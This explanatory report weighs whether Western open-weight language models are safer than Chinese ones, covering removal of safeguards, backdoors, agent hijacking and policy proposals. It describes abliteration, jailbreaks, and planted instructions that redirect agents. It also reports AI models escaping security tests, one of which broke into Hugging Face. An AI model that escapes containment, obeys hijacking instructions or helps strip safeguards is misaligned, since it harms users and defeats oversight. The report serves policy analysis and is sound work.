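# Are Western open-weight AI models safer than Chinese ones?

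## What open-weight models are and what "safer" can mean

A large language model is a program that writes text or computer code by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the user's words. Its output depends on its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that its developer set during training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on their own machines and sell access to the models. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter, and nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded.

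Chinese laboratories publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and many people in the United States and Europe would like Western ones to take their place. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called in August 2026 for lower American barriers to open models so that US firms could compete with Chinese rivals, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Launches New AI Model as Zuckerberg Champions Open-weight Push* (2026). The case for Western models is partly commercial and partly about safety. The safety argument depends on people using a Western open model who would otherwise have used a Chinese one. Critics answer that users can strip the safety training out of any downloaded model, so a model's country of origin changes little for someone who means harm. The two sides often mean different things by "safer", and separating those meanings resolves some of the disagreement.

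### What a release contains

Developers usually release a model by posting it on Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than three million public models. The download contains the weights, the configuration files that software needs to load them, and usually a short description and a licence. With these files, anyone who has a powerful enough computer can run the model. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), notes that people can do this entirely outside the developer's app or programming interface and keep their own data in-house.

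Most releases leave out the training data and the recipe, meaning the code and the many choices the developer made in turning that data into a model, so many people object to the label "open source". Some developers publish more. Nvidia releases most of the data behind its Nemotron models along with a detailed technical report, and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi published some of the practice environments in which it trained MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*). The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, goes furthest, publishing the data, code and weights for its Olmo models.

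Nobody can read a weight file the way a programmer reads source code. An outsider can put questions to the model and study the answers, but the file contains no record of what went into training. This leaves room for a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a certain phrase in the prompt. A tester who never types the phrase sees an ordinary model. (A cruder danger is ordinary malicious code packed in with the download. Hugging Face scans for it but warns users to take care all the same, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026).)

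People usually modify popular models, creating what are called derivative models. They fine-tune a model by training it further on data they have selected, such as a law firm's contracts, or compress it to fit smaller machines. Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF* is a typical derivative. Unsloth, a third party, converted one of Nvidia's models into a format that runs in desktop apps and posted the result under its own name. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Hugging Face survey.

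### Why nobody can recall it

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can patch the model or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version, but copies already downloaded will keep working. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, releasing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor its use, improve its safeguards, control who has access or withdraw it.

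Taking down a model's web page does little to stop people from using copies they have already downloaded. In autumn 2026 Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for breaking its content policy, according to Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*. The original GLM-5.3 came out on 4 September, and soon afterwards Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open models, listed about 410,000 downloads of it. Some of these may be repeat downloads by one company's servers, but no one could track down that many copies.

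This permanence is also a large part of why users like open-weight models. AISI points out that users can rely on a downloaded model as a base because no provider can change or retire it.

### Safeguards in the model and safeguards around it

Developers can put protections in two places. Model-level safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the weights, so that even a downloaded copy of the model declines, say, a request to write ransomware. System-level safeguards are classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and replies), logs and account controls. The host runs these on its own machines, so they don't come with the download.

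Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has existed in both settings. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company put the model on its own website, apps and paid interface on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. For those twelve days, every request went through Moonshot's computers. If a customer asked for ransomware and the model did not refuse, Moonshot could still block the reply, keep a record and close the account.

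Then the weights went up on Hugging Face, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed. Someone who runs them on a private server gets the same model with the same trained refusals, and Moonshot sees nothing. Whoever owns the server can add classifiers and logs of their own, as a bank probably would and a criminal would not. (A private server here means a serious one. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at half a byte each come to about 1.4 terabytes.)

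The person who owns the server can also try to remove the model's refusals, either by fine-tuning it or by editing its weights directly, a technique called abliteration. AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights.

A third kind of protection is to release a model that is worse at dangerous tasks. Moonshot says it did this with K3.1 Pro by cutting hacking material from the training data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). By the company's own figures, the released model solves 81% of the problems on a hard cybersecurity test, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version (Metro Libre, *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The reduction is real but not very big. It also doesn't affect Kimi K3, the model Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from, which was released in July and whose weights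 were already public.

### The main models in late 2026

In this report, a Chinese open model is one that a developer in mainland China first trained and released, and a Western open model is one from a developer in the United States, Europe or an allied country. The table lists the main model families whose weights were public by early December 2026, but new versions appear every few months.

| Country | Developer | Model | Weights released | Licence |
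|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 26 August 2026 | Qwen Community License 1.0 |
| China | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 4 September 2026 | Z.ai's own |
| China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | October 2026 | MIT |
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Moonshot's own |
| US | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| France | Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
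| US | Meta | Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| US | Reflection | Beam 1.0 | by 20 October 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| US | Nvidia | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | October 2026 | OpenMDW 1.1 |

The dates and licences for Qwen and GLM come from Interconnects, and those for DeepSeek and Beam come from Brand and Lambert, who call Beam the strongest American open model under a permissive licence. The licence for Muse Glimmer comes from Singh in *Knowledge Nugget*, who says the model has 30 billion parameters and can run on a home computer with a single graphics card. The table includes the two models from 2025 because they were the only non-Chinese entries among the 25 highest-scoring open models that Meinhardt and colleagues took from a public leaderboard in December 2025.

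MiniMax, a Chinese start-up, also releases large open models. Other Western models include Olmo, Google's Gemma models, and Inkling, a 952-billion-parameter model from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Nvidia has announced Nemotron 4 Super, a successor to its current line, for early 2027.

MIT and Apache 2.0 are old software licences that let people use, change and resell the work with very few conditions. The companies' own licences set more conditions. Under Moonshot's, a firm that sells access to K3.1 Pro and takes in over $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and products with more than 100 million monthly users must display the model's name. These terms protect the developer's business, but a licence does little to prevent crime because it only deters people who care about being sued.

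The line between Chinese and Western models is less clear than the table suggests. In the first seven months of 2026, most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters were Chinese models that US companies had fine-tuned, compressed, converted or adapted to particular chips, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on another Hugging Face survey. Under the definition above, those still count as Chinese. Nemotron counts as Western, though Brand and Lambert say that Nvidia's training recipes have long relied heavily on DeepSeek models. They raise the point because the US Department of Homeland Security has restricted DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement, and they are unsure whether the order covers a model that learned from DeepSeek's output.

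### Five meanings of "safer"

People who say that one open model is safer than another may mean any of these:

1. It is harder for a deliberate attacker to misuse. The attacker has the weights, some skill and plenty of time, so the test is what he can get out of the model after working on it. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. That baseline is high and rising: AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both free to download, matched the hacking skill of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier.

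2. It is more reliable for ordinary users and companies, who mostly run a model as they find it. They want it to do legitimate work and to hold up when other people try to abuse it. One form of abuse is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Another is agent hijacking. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by opening files or sending email, and an attacker can hide instructions in something the agent reads and so turn it from its user's task to his own.

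3. It is less censored or politically slanted. This is about what the model writes on, say, Taiwan or the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and whether it leaves things out without telling the reader.

4. It is less likely to hide planted behaviour, such as a backdoor. Testing helps less here than elsewhere, because a tester has to guess the trigger. People therefore fall back on how far they trust the developer and everyone else who has handled the files.

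5. Its developer tests it, discloses the results and answers for them. Some companies publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. This describes an organisation, and two companies with very different policies could release models that behave identically.

These can differ completely, as one example shows. Suppose two open models, one Western and one Chinese, are equally good at reading computer code. An analyst at a company that has just been hacked gives each model a piece of malware and asks what it does and how it got past the login page. An attacker makes the same request about the same malware because he wants to use it.

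Now suppose that the software contains a hidden instruction to email the company's passwords to a stranger, and that the Western model ignores it while the Chinese model follows it. The Western model is then much safer for ordinary users like the analyst, who would lose her passwords with the Chinese one. But it gives no extra protection against the attacker. He runs his own copy on his own machine, and nobody is hiding instructions in his files. If the Western model refuses to explain the software to him, he can strip out the refusals or get the same explanation from the Chinese model.

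Refusals can also hinder defenders, who are less likely in an emergency than a patient attacker to spend time removing them. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face investigated, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and it turned to a Chinese open-weight model, according to Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Those American models were hosted, so the episode doesn't compare Western open models with Chinese ones, but it does show that a safeguard can get in a defender's way.

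Reducing the model's skill, as Moonshot says it did, gives both attackers and analysts worse explanations of malicious software.

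## The case for Western models as a safer substitute

Most people who want Western open models to replace Chinese ones accept that an attacker can remove the refusals from either. Simon Hedlin (2026) concedes this in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, but he still favours American releases because the alternative he considers is people downloading Chinese models.

### The argument step by step

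Put as strongly as possible, the argument has four premises:

1. People will use capable open-weight models whatever Western developers do, because Chinese laboratories already publish them and nobody can recall the copies.
2. The Chinese models are worse for most users. Outsiders can jailbreak or hijack them more easily, they censor some subjects, and users have less reason to trust the companies that made them.
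3. If a Western open model were about as good and as cheap, many of those users would switch to it.
4. The Western model would be better on the points where the Chinese ones are weak, and publishing it would not create new dangers that outweigh the gain.

If all four hold, Western releases lower total risk.

Advocates often leave the fourth premise unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 companies run customer-service agents on a Chinese model, and 10% of them lose data each year because someone hijacks the agent, compared with 2% on a Western open model. If 300 companies switch, 24 fewer lose data each year. But some companies may switch from a hosted American model, where the provider screens every request and only 1% lose data. If 100 do, one more company loses data each year, which still leaves a large overall gain. This calculation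 leaves out attackers, who may download the new model because it is better at hacking than anything they had before.

### Which premises the advocates lean on

Hedlin relies on the first and third premises. If the United States gave up on open models, he argues, Chinese ones would keep spreading in other countries, and malicious actors could download them anyway. He doesn't think closed American models can replace open ones, because open models are often cheaper and companies and researchers like being able to customise and host them.

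The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, relies on the second premise. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, which it published in October 2026, lists four risks. Chinese models are easier to jailbreak and hijack, according to tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some write less secure code depending on who the user is. Chinese models also repeat Beijing's official views. And they might hide planted behaviour, since Chinese law obliges companies to help state intelligence and outsiders can't check how a model was trained. The institute's researchers acknowledge that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model, but they don't think users should bear the burden of proof when these models are entering water and power systems.

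CAISI's tests also give the institute some support for the fourth premise. OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so publishing the weights did not by itself make a model weak. The researchers also suggest that making a model easy to jailbreak is "perhaps a deliberate decision" on China's part. The tests can't establish that, because a company that spent little on safety training could end up with the same scores.

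Other advocates worry more about dependence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in June 2026 that widespread use of Chinese systems gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger." It also listed embedded ideology and security flaws among the drawbacks (CNAS, 2026). The Republican chairmen of two House committees reached a similar view in an investigation published in November 2026. They concluded that the United States lacks open models that match Chinese ones on price and performance, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Their remedy is a better American alternative, so the third premise is central to their case.

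In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Tom Uren (2026) supports the remedy but finds the lawmakers "a bit handwavy" about specific risks. They warn that ordinary security tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but he says this is probably true of any AI system. He thinks the bigger danger is that American labs will lose the market to far cheaper models that are good enough. A reader could accept his argument and still doubt that Chinese models are less safe.

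The White House had made a looser version of the case in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, a list of policies for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The passage on open models is mostly about influence. In it, the White House argued that open models could become global standards in business and academic research, that America needed leading ones founded on American values, and that the government should support them while leaving each developer to decide what to release. Elsewhere in the plan, it asked the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, which is relevant to the second premise.

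OpenAI released gpt-oss about two weeks later. In a statement quoted by Awesome Capital (2025), it said the models would help smaller organisations and emerging markets that might be unable to afford proprietary ones, and that broad access to capable models made in the US "helps expand democratic AI rails". Its safety reasoning was about marginal risk. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, which is the kind of finding the fourth premise needs. Transformer objects that this standard keeps changing and is set by a company's internal rules without outside oversight. Each time someone publishes a stronger model, the next developer can publish one just as strong and pass the same test.

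### The July 2026 letter and who stayed out

According to Emily Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026, and the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted an open letter against restricting open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the expanded version of that letter.

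Microsoft organised the letter, which 235 companies had signed by 2 August, according to Simon Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories include Meta, Amazon and SpaceX, and European firms such as Mistral, SAP and Siemens. Google and OpenAI joined the weekend after the launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue against a ban because attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. Outsiders can examine an open model, find its flaws and build safeguards for it. Relying on a few closed models also lets a single breach or failure do a lot of damage.

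The letter defends openness in general. The signatories never mention China, and everything they write about inspection and defence applies to Kimi K3 as much as to Nvidia's Nemotron. The letter therefore supports the fourth premise, that a Western release would not do more harm than good, but not the second. Some signatories wanted Chinese models to stay available. Michele Catasta, the president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that a ban would set "an awful precedent" and that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices.

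Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Thinking Machines Lab and the Allen Institute for AI, which both publish open models, are also missing from Microsoft's list, though that doesn't mean they refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In the statement Anthropic published, he asked instead for limits on China's access to powerful chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's output), and safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

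Amodei also rejected the signatories' claim about defence. He thinks open access is at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders. In biology, for example, he argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years, even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the development of Covid vaccines. He wants developers to settle such questions by testing models before release. If he is right about biology, a very capable Western open model could fail the fourth premise however well it resists hijacking.

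Both sides had money at stake. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and that Replit benefits from cheap models it can customise. Anthropic sells closed models. OpenAI does too, and two days before the letter it was warning policymakers about powerful open models alongside Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said at the time that advances in Chinese models were "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models.

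### Two further gains that Hedlin claims

Hedlin thinks American open models would improve safety even beyond the users they win over, partly because the United States could invent better safeguards and spread them through its own releases. These would include ways to remove dangerous abilities, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, and guardrails that users cannot easily strip out. He argues that America is well placed to develop them because it leads in safety research and hosts an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. It could also share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

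This part of the case depends on research that hasn't yet succeeded, since today's guardrails are easy to remove. An American laboratory could also publish a new method in a paper without releasing a model. Releasing the model helps more when people build on it. If a developer has left dangerous material out of the training data, someone who fine-tunes the model for a hospital starts with a model that wasn't trained on it, and doesn't need to know how the developer made it.

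His other reason is that American open models could make it easier to negotiate with China. Rules for open models will probably have to differ from rules for closed ones, because a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it. If only China publishes powerful open models, America gives up nothing by proposing to restrict them, and Beijing may see the proposal as an excuse to cripple Chinese companies. If both countries publish them, both give something up. This is plausible, but the two countries also need to want an agreement, and having strong open models could equally make each government reluctant to give up an advantage.

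### The proposals and what they assume about safety

Hedlin's first proposal is an advance market commitment. The government would set performance and safety criteria and promise a fixed sum to any American laboratory that delivers an open model meeting them. It would pay only for success and take no share in the company. Hedlin wants tens of billions of dollars for this because open-weight laboratories give away their main product and so struggle to raise money.

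The scheme requires officials to define a safe open model. Axios reported in July 2026 that there were no detailed safety standards even for American models. If officials only check whether the model refuses harmful requests on the day of delivery, a laboratory could collect the money for a model whose refusals a user can remove the same day. To reward lasting safety, officials would have to pay experts to attack the model by fine-tuning it and editing its weights before paying the laboratory.

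His second proposal is that government agencies that benefit from running and customising their own models should favour secure American open ones when purchasing. This would build on the Genesis Open Models Initiative, an Energy Department programme that promotes open models. Hedlin wants agencies to choose these over closed models, so the direct effect would be to replace one kind of American model with another. An agency would give up the closed-model provider's system-level safeguards and have to run its own. Any displacement of Chinese models would come later and indirectly, if the revenue paid for American open models good enough to win other customers.

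The third proposal is licensed distillation, in which open-weight laboratories would pay companies with the best closed models for the right to train on those models' output. The companies object to Chinese laboratories doing this without permission. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling an Anthropic model. The House chairmen also want American developers to have lawful access to frontier models for training, as part of a national initiative that would include public computing power, shared testing facilities and federal purchases. Uren expects fierce lobbying against it from OpenAI and Anthropic.

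Licensed distillation would probably make American open models more capable, but not necessarily safer. A laboratory could license thousands of worked solutions to programming problems and train its model to program better without teaching it to refuse what the original model refuses. To get those refusals, it would have to license examples of them too, and users could still remove them from the new model.

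The leading laboratories want Congress to give them an antitrust safe harbour so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, without risking a breach of competition law. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any laboratory claiming this protection should have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each one passes an independent risk evaluation. The institute's researchers think developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are one-off events that nobody can plan around. With regular releases, many hosting companies could compete to offer the same American model, which would push its price towards the cost of computing.

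The evaluation makes this proposal the most safety-conscious of the group, but the requirements for a model are in tension. It has to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish, without revealing so much that rivals can copy the laboratory's best work. The researchers believe such models exist, though they admit the range may be narrow. If evaluators reject a model, the schedule slips, and developers lose the predictability that was supposed to attract them.

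In August 2026, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argued that any risk assessment programme the administration set up should include open models. An advance purchase or a scheduled release would be easier to defend if the same evaluators tested every model and published their results.

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill in Congress, would require the government to compare American and Chinese open models. It would direct the Commerce Department to find out what stops people from adopting American open models and to support their use. According to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), the department would also have to assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including censorship, supply-chain security, safeguards against misuse, and help with chemical or biological weapons. It would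 publish the findings and compare the models' adoption, cost, capabilities and performance with those of American ones. Only models developed and released by "U.S. persons" count as qualified, so models from France's Mistral would not.

Evans's bill, H.R. 10152, reached the House on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026). It passed an Energy and Commerce subcommittee on 1 September. The full committee votes next, but there was no public sign of a vote by early December. Other AI bills have also moved slowly. Akul Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that eleven cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

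Evans's bill will die if it is unfinished when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Evans is a Republican, so a new version would need Democratic leaders to take it up.

### Which premises could fail

All four premises are at least partly empirical. The first, that people will use open models anyway, is the most certain of the four for models that are already public, but it is less certain for future ones. Beijing could restrict releases, or Chinese companies could keep their best models closed. Existing copies would still work, but they would become less attractive as newer models came out.

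The second premise combines several claims, and some of them can be false while others are true. Testers can measure how often a model obeys hidden instructions or gives slanted answers, and a new Chinese release could do much better than the last. Trust is harder to measure, and a user who worries about Chinese intelligence law may reasonably keep worrying after a model has passed every test.

The third premise is a prediction about customers. Uren reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, told the House investigators they choose models on performance, cost, latency (how quickly a model responds) and flexibility. Safety isn't on that list, so a Western model that is safer but slower or more expensive might win over few users.

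Trying to satisfy the third premise could make the fourth fail. To draw users away from Chinese models, a Western model has to be at least as useful, and for programmers that means being very good at code. A model that can find and fix software flaws can often exploit them too. The developer might be able to cut the hacking skill and keep most of the model's other abilities, as Moonshot says it tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If it can't, the release that draws the most users from Chinese models may also help attackers the most.

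## The case that origin does not matter because safeguards can be removed

People who doubt that Western open models would be safer usually point out that an attacker can remove a model's safeguards. Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model and asks it to write a ransomware attack on a hospital. If it refuses, he can fine-tune the refusals away, edit them out of the weights, or find a copy that someone else has already altered. After that, he is limited by how good the model is at hacking and by what his computer can run. The developer's country makes no difference to him.

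He can also keep several models and use whichever is best. Let *c* stand for how much harmful work a model can do once someone has removed its refusals. The help he gets from open models is then the largest *c* among all the models ever published:

help = max(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ)

Suppose the best Chinese model can finish 60 out of 100 hacking tasks. A Western model that also finishes 60 gives an attacker who can remove safeguards nothing new, however well its developer trained it to refuse, but one that finishes 75 makes him more dangerous.

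The case for Western substitutes doesn't extend to attackers. A company that switches to a Western model is no longer exposed to the Chinese model's weaknesses, but an attacker can keep using his copies of the Chinese model. A new release may help him, but it can't make him less capable.

Two models with equal test scores can still pose different risks, though. Few criminals could run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. A Western model with the same hacking skill that ran on one graphics card would make that skill available to many more people. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab considered whether the model's harmful abilities would be meaningfully easier to use because it was easy to customise and access, even if those abilities were no greater than those of existing models (*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, 2026).

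### How much the argument depends on easy removal

The argument depends on safeguards being easy to remove, and most specialists think they are. UK AISI found that safeguards barely got in the way when it tested the hacking skills of recent open models. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on open weights "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. An attacker may not even have to remove them himself, since Transformer reported thousands of "uncensored" or abliterated models on Hugging Face. These include hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, so people are removing safeguards from American models as well as Chinese ones.

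Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University reports in Tech Policy Press that Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. The answer would not necessarily have worked. A poor model with no refusals may give a confident-sounding but useless recipe, which is why the argument depends so heavily on how capable the model is.

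Safeguards on closed models can be bypassed too. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But the companies that host closed models can still catch abuse, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot. According to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported accounts.

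### Where to draw the line

People who accept this reasoning disagree about what developers should do. Henry Papadatos, of the safety non-profit SaferAI, takes the strictest view. He says in The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He also says that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", meaning that safeguards matter as much as the model. The two remarks are consistent because a host's safeguards aren't released with the weights, so a rule about publishing has to limit the model's capabilities.

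Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks open models also help defenders a lot, since a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, saying a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

A fixed limit on the capability of open models has a drawback once another developer has exceeded it. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is public, and CAISI (2026) judged its hacking skill similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier. If that level of skill is too dangerous to publish, an American laboratory should not release the weights of an equally skilled model. But withholding them would not protect anyone from GLM-5.2, and it would leave companies that want a Western alternative with one fewer option.

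OpenAI and Thinking Machines judge a release by how much risk it adds beyond existing models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological and hacking tasks, then compared it with other open and closed models. Thinking Machines ran a similar study on Inkling and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. Both companies tried to measure how capable the model would be after an attacker modified it, which is the right thing to measure if refusals are easy to remove.

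The weakness of this approach is the moving baseline that Transformer objected to, which a fixed limit doesn't have. Ten releases, each only slightly better at hacking than the last, can all pass the test and still add up to a large increase in hacking skill.

Thinking Machines also wants to widen access in stages, for example through a monitored interface or by giving vetted defenders access first. Its researchers argue that a model too risky to publish today could become less risky as people patch their software and build better defences. This is plausible for hacking, because a software flaw stays fixed once it is patched, but less plausible for biology if Amodei is right that defences against a new virus would take years to put in place.

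Chinese developers can also test before they publish. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the weights three weeks after the announcement. Any refusals it added in that time can be removed as easily as those in gpt-oss.

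### Tiered release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose a graduated system. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, and also wrote the Transformer article. Under their proposal, government AI safety institutes would lead the work of setting risk thresholds and testing methods, and developers would have to show that a model was safe enough before publishing it. The more dangerous the model, the tighter the access:

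- Most models would stay open for anyone to download.
- Models above a threshold that were still valuable to science would go only to researchers whose credentials someone had checked. The authors compare this to UK Biobank, which vets researchers before giving them access to medical data.
- Other researchers could use a sandbox, where they can experiment with a model without getting its raw weights.
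- Some models would stay closed to almost everyone. "If a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all," they write.

The second tier is the most fragile, because one careless or dishonest researcher could permanently leak the weights. A sandbox avoids that by keeping the model on someone else's machines, but its users lose much of what makes open weights attractive, such as privacy and independence from the provider.

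The system also needs nearly every serious developer to take part. Özcan and colleagues compare DeepSeek's R1 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic kept closed and flagged as a potentially high risk for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An updated version of R1 was free to download in 2025 and beat Opus 4 on general capability scores. They admit that those scores don't measure weapons risk. The comparison is also a little unfair, since Anthropic sells access to its models and would probably have kept Opus 4 closed anyway. Still, it illustrates the problem with partial participation. If American and European developers followed the tiers and Chinese ones didn't, attackers would use the Chinese models.

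They also hope for safeguards that survive modification. They discuss training that makes safeguards harder to remove, encrypting the weights so that only authorised users can alter them, and unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. They call all of these early-stage. If one of them worked, origin could matter to an attacker, because a Western model might have a protection he couldn't undo while a Chinese one didn't. He could still use an older or less protected model, so the protection would matter most in models that were better than anything already public. Chinese developers might also soon adopt similar protections. Moonshot has already tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by cutting material from its training data.

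### Anthropic's position

Anthropic shares the worry that safeguards can be removed but doesn't want a ban. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Amodei describes two dangers. He is most concerned that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or to repress its own people. He says this danger doesn't depend on whether the models have open weights, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and handed to the Chinese army.

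His second concern is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, along with models that have serious alignment problems and pursue things their developers didn't intend. Here he thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones, and that "it does not matter whether they come from China or anywhere else". He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is a good reason to think a ban wouldn't stop attackers, but it doesn't address the risk that businesses might themselves be victims, for instance when someone hijacks an agent they have built on a Chinese model.

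The mandatory tests that Amodei wants would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He would rely on the tests to show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce that risk. He mentions that modular training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched, might make open models safer. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because preventing them is in its interest too.

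Amodei doesn't say what result should stop a release. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. If so, his condition might soon exclude the strongest open models even without a ban. Critics of the closed laboratories see a commercial motive in this. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that scrutiny of open models could turn into regulatory capture, with rules that protect the largest companies from competitors.

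MacCarthy would go further than Amodei and ban any model that fails its assessment, open or closed, foreign or American. He argues that the ban could be enforced because most people need a site like Hugging Face or a cloud company like Amazon to use a large open model, and American law reaches both. A ban would probably keep a model away from ordinary companies and many casual criminals, but a skilled group with its own computers, or one in a country outside the agreement, could still run it.

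These positions lead to different decisions about whether to release a Western model that hacks exactly as well as the best Chinese one. Papadatos's rule would keep it closed if that skill counts as dangerous. By OpenAI's and Thinking Machines' reasoning, releasing it would probably be acceptable, since attackers would gain little. Amodei would test it first, and Özcan and colleagues would decide who got access based on its risk. None of them would treat its Western origin as a reason to release it.

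### Users who are not attackers

The argument holds up well in the case of a determined attacker, but most users have no reason to remove a model's safeguards.

MacCarthy argues that developers shouldn't leave out a safeguard just because someone might remove it, since accidents can happen without a criminal removing anything. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test because of a setup mistake and altered another company's systems. Cybersecurity researchers say that Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's site.

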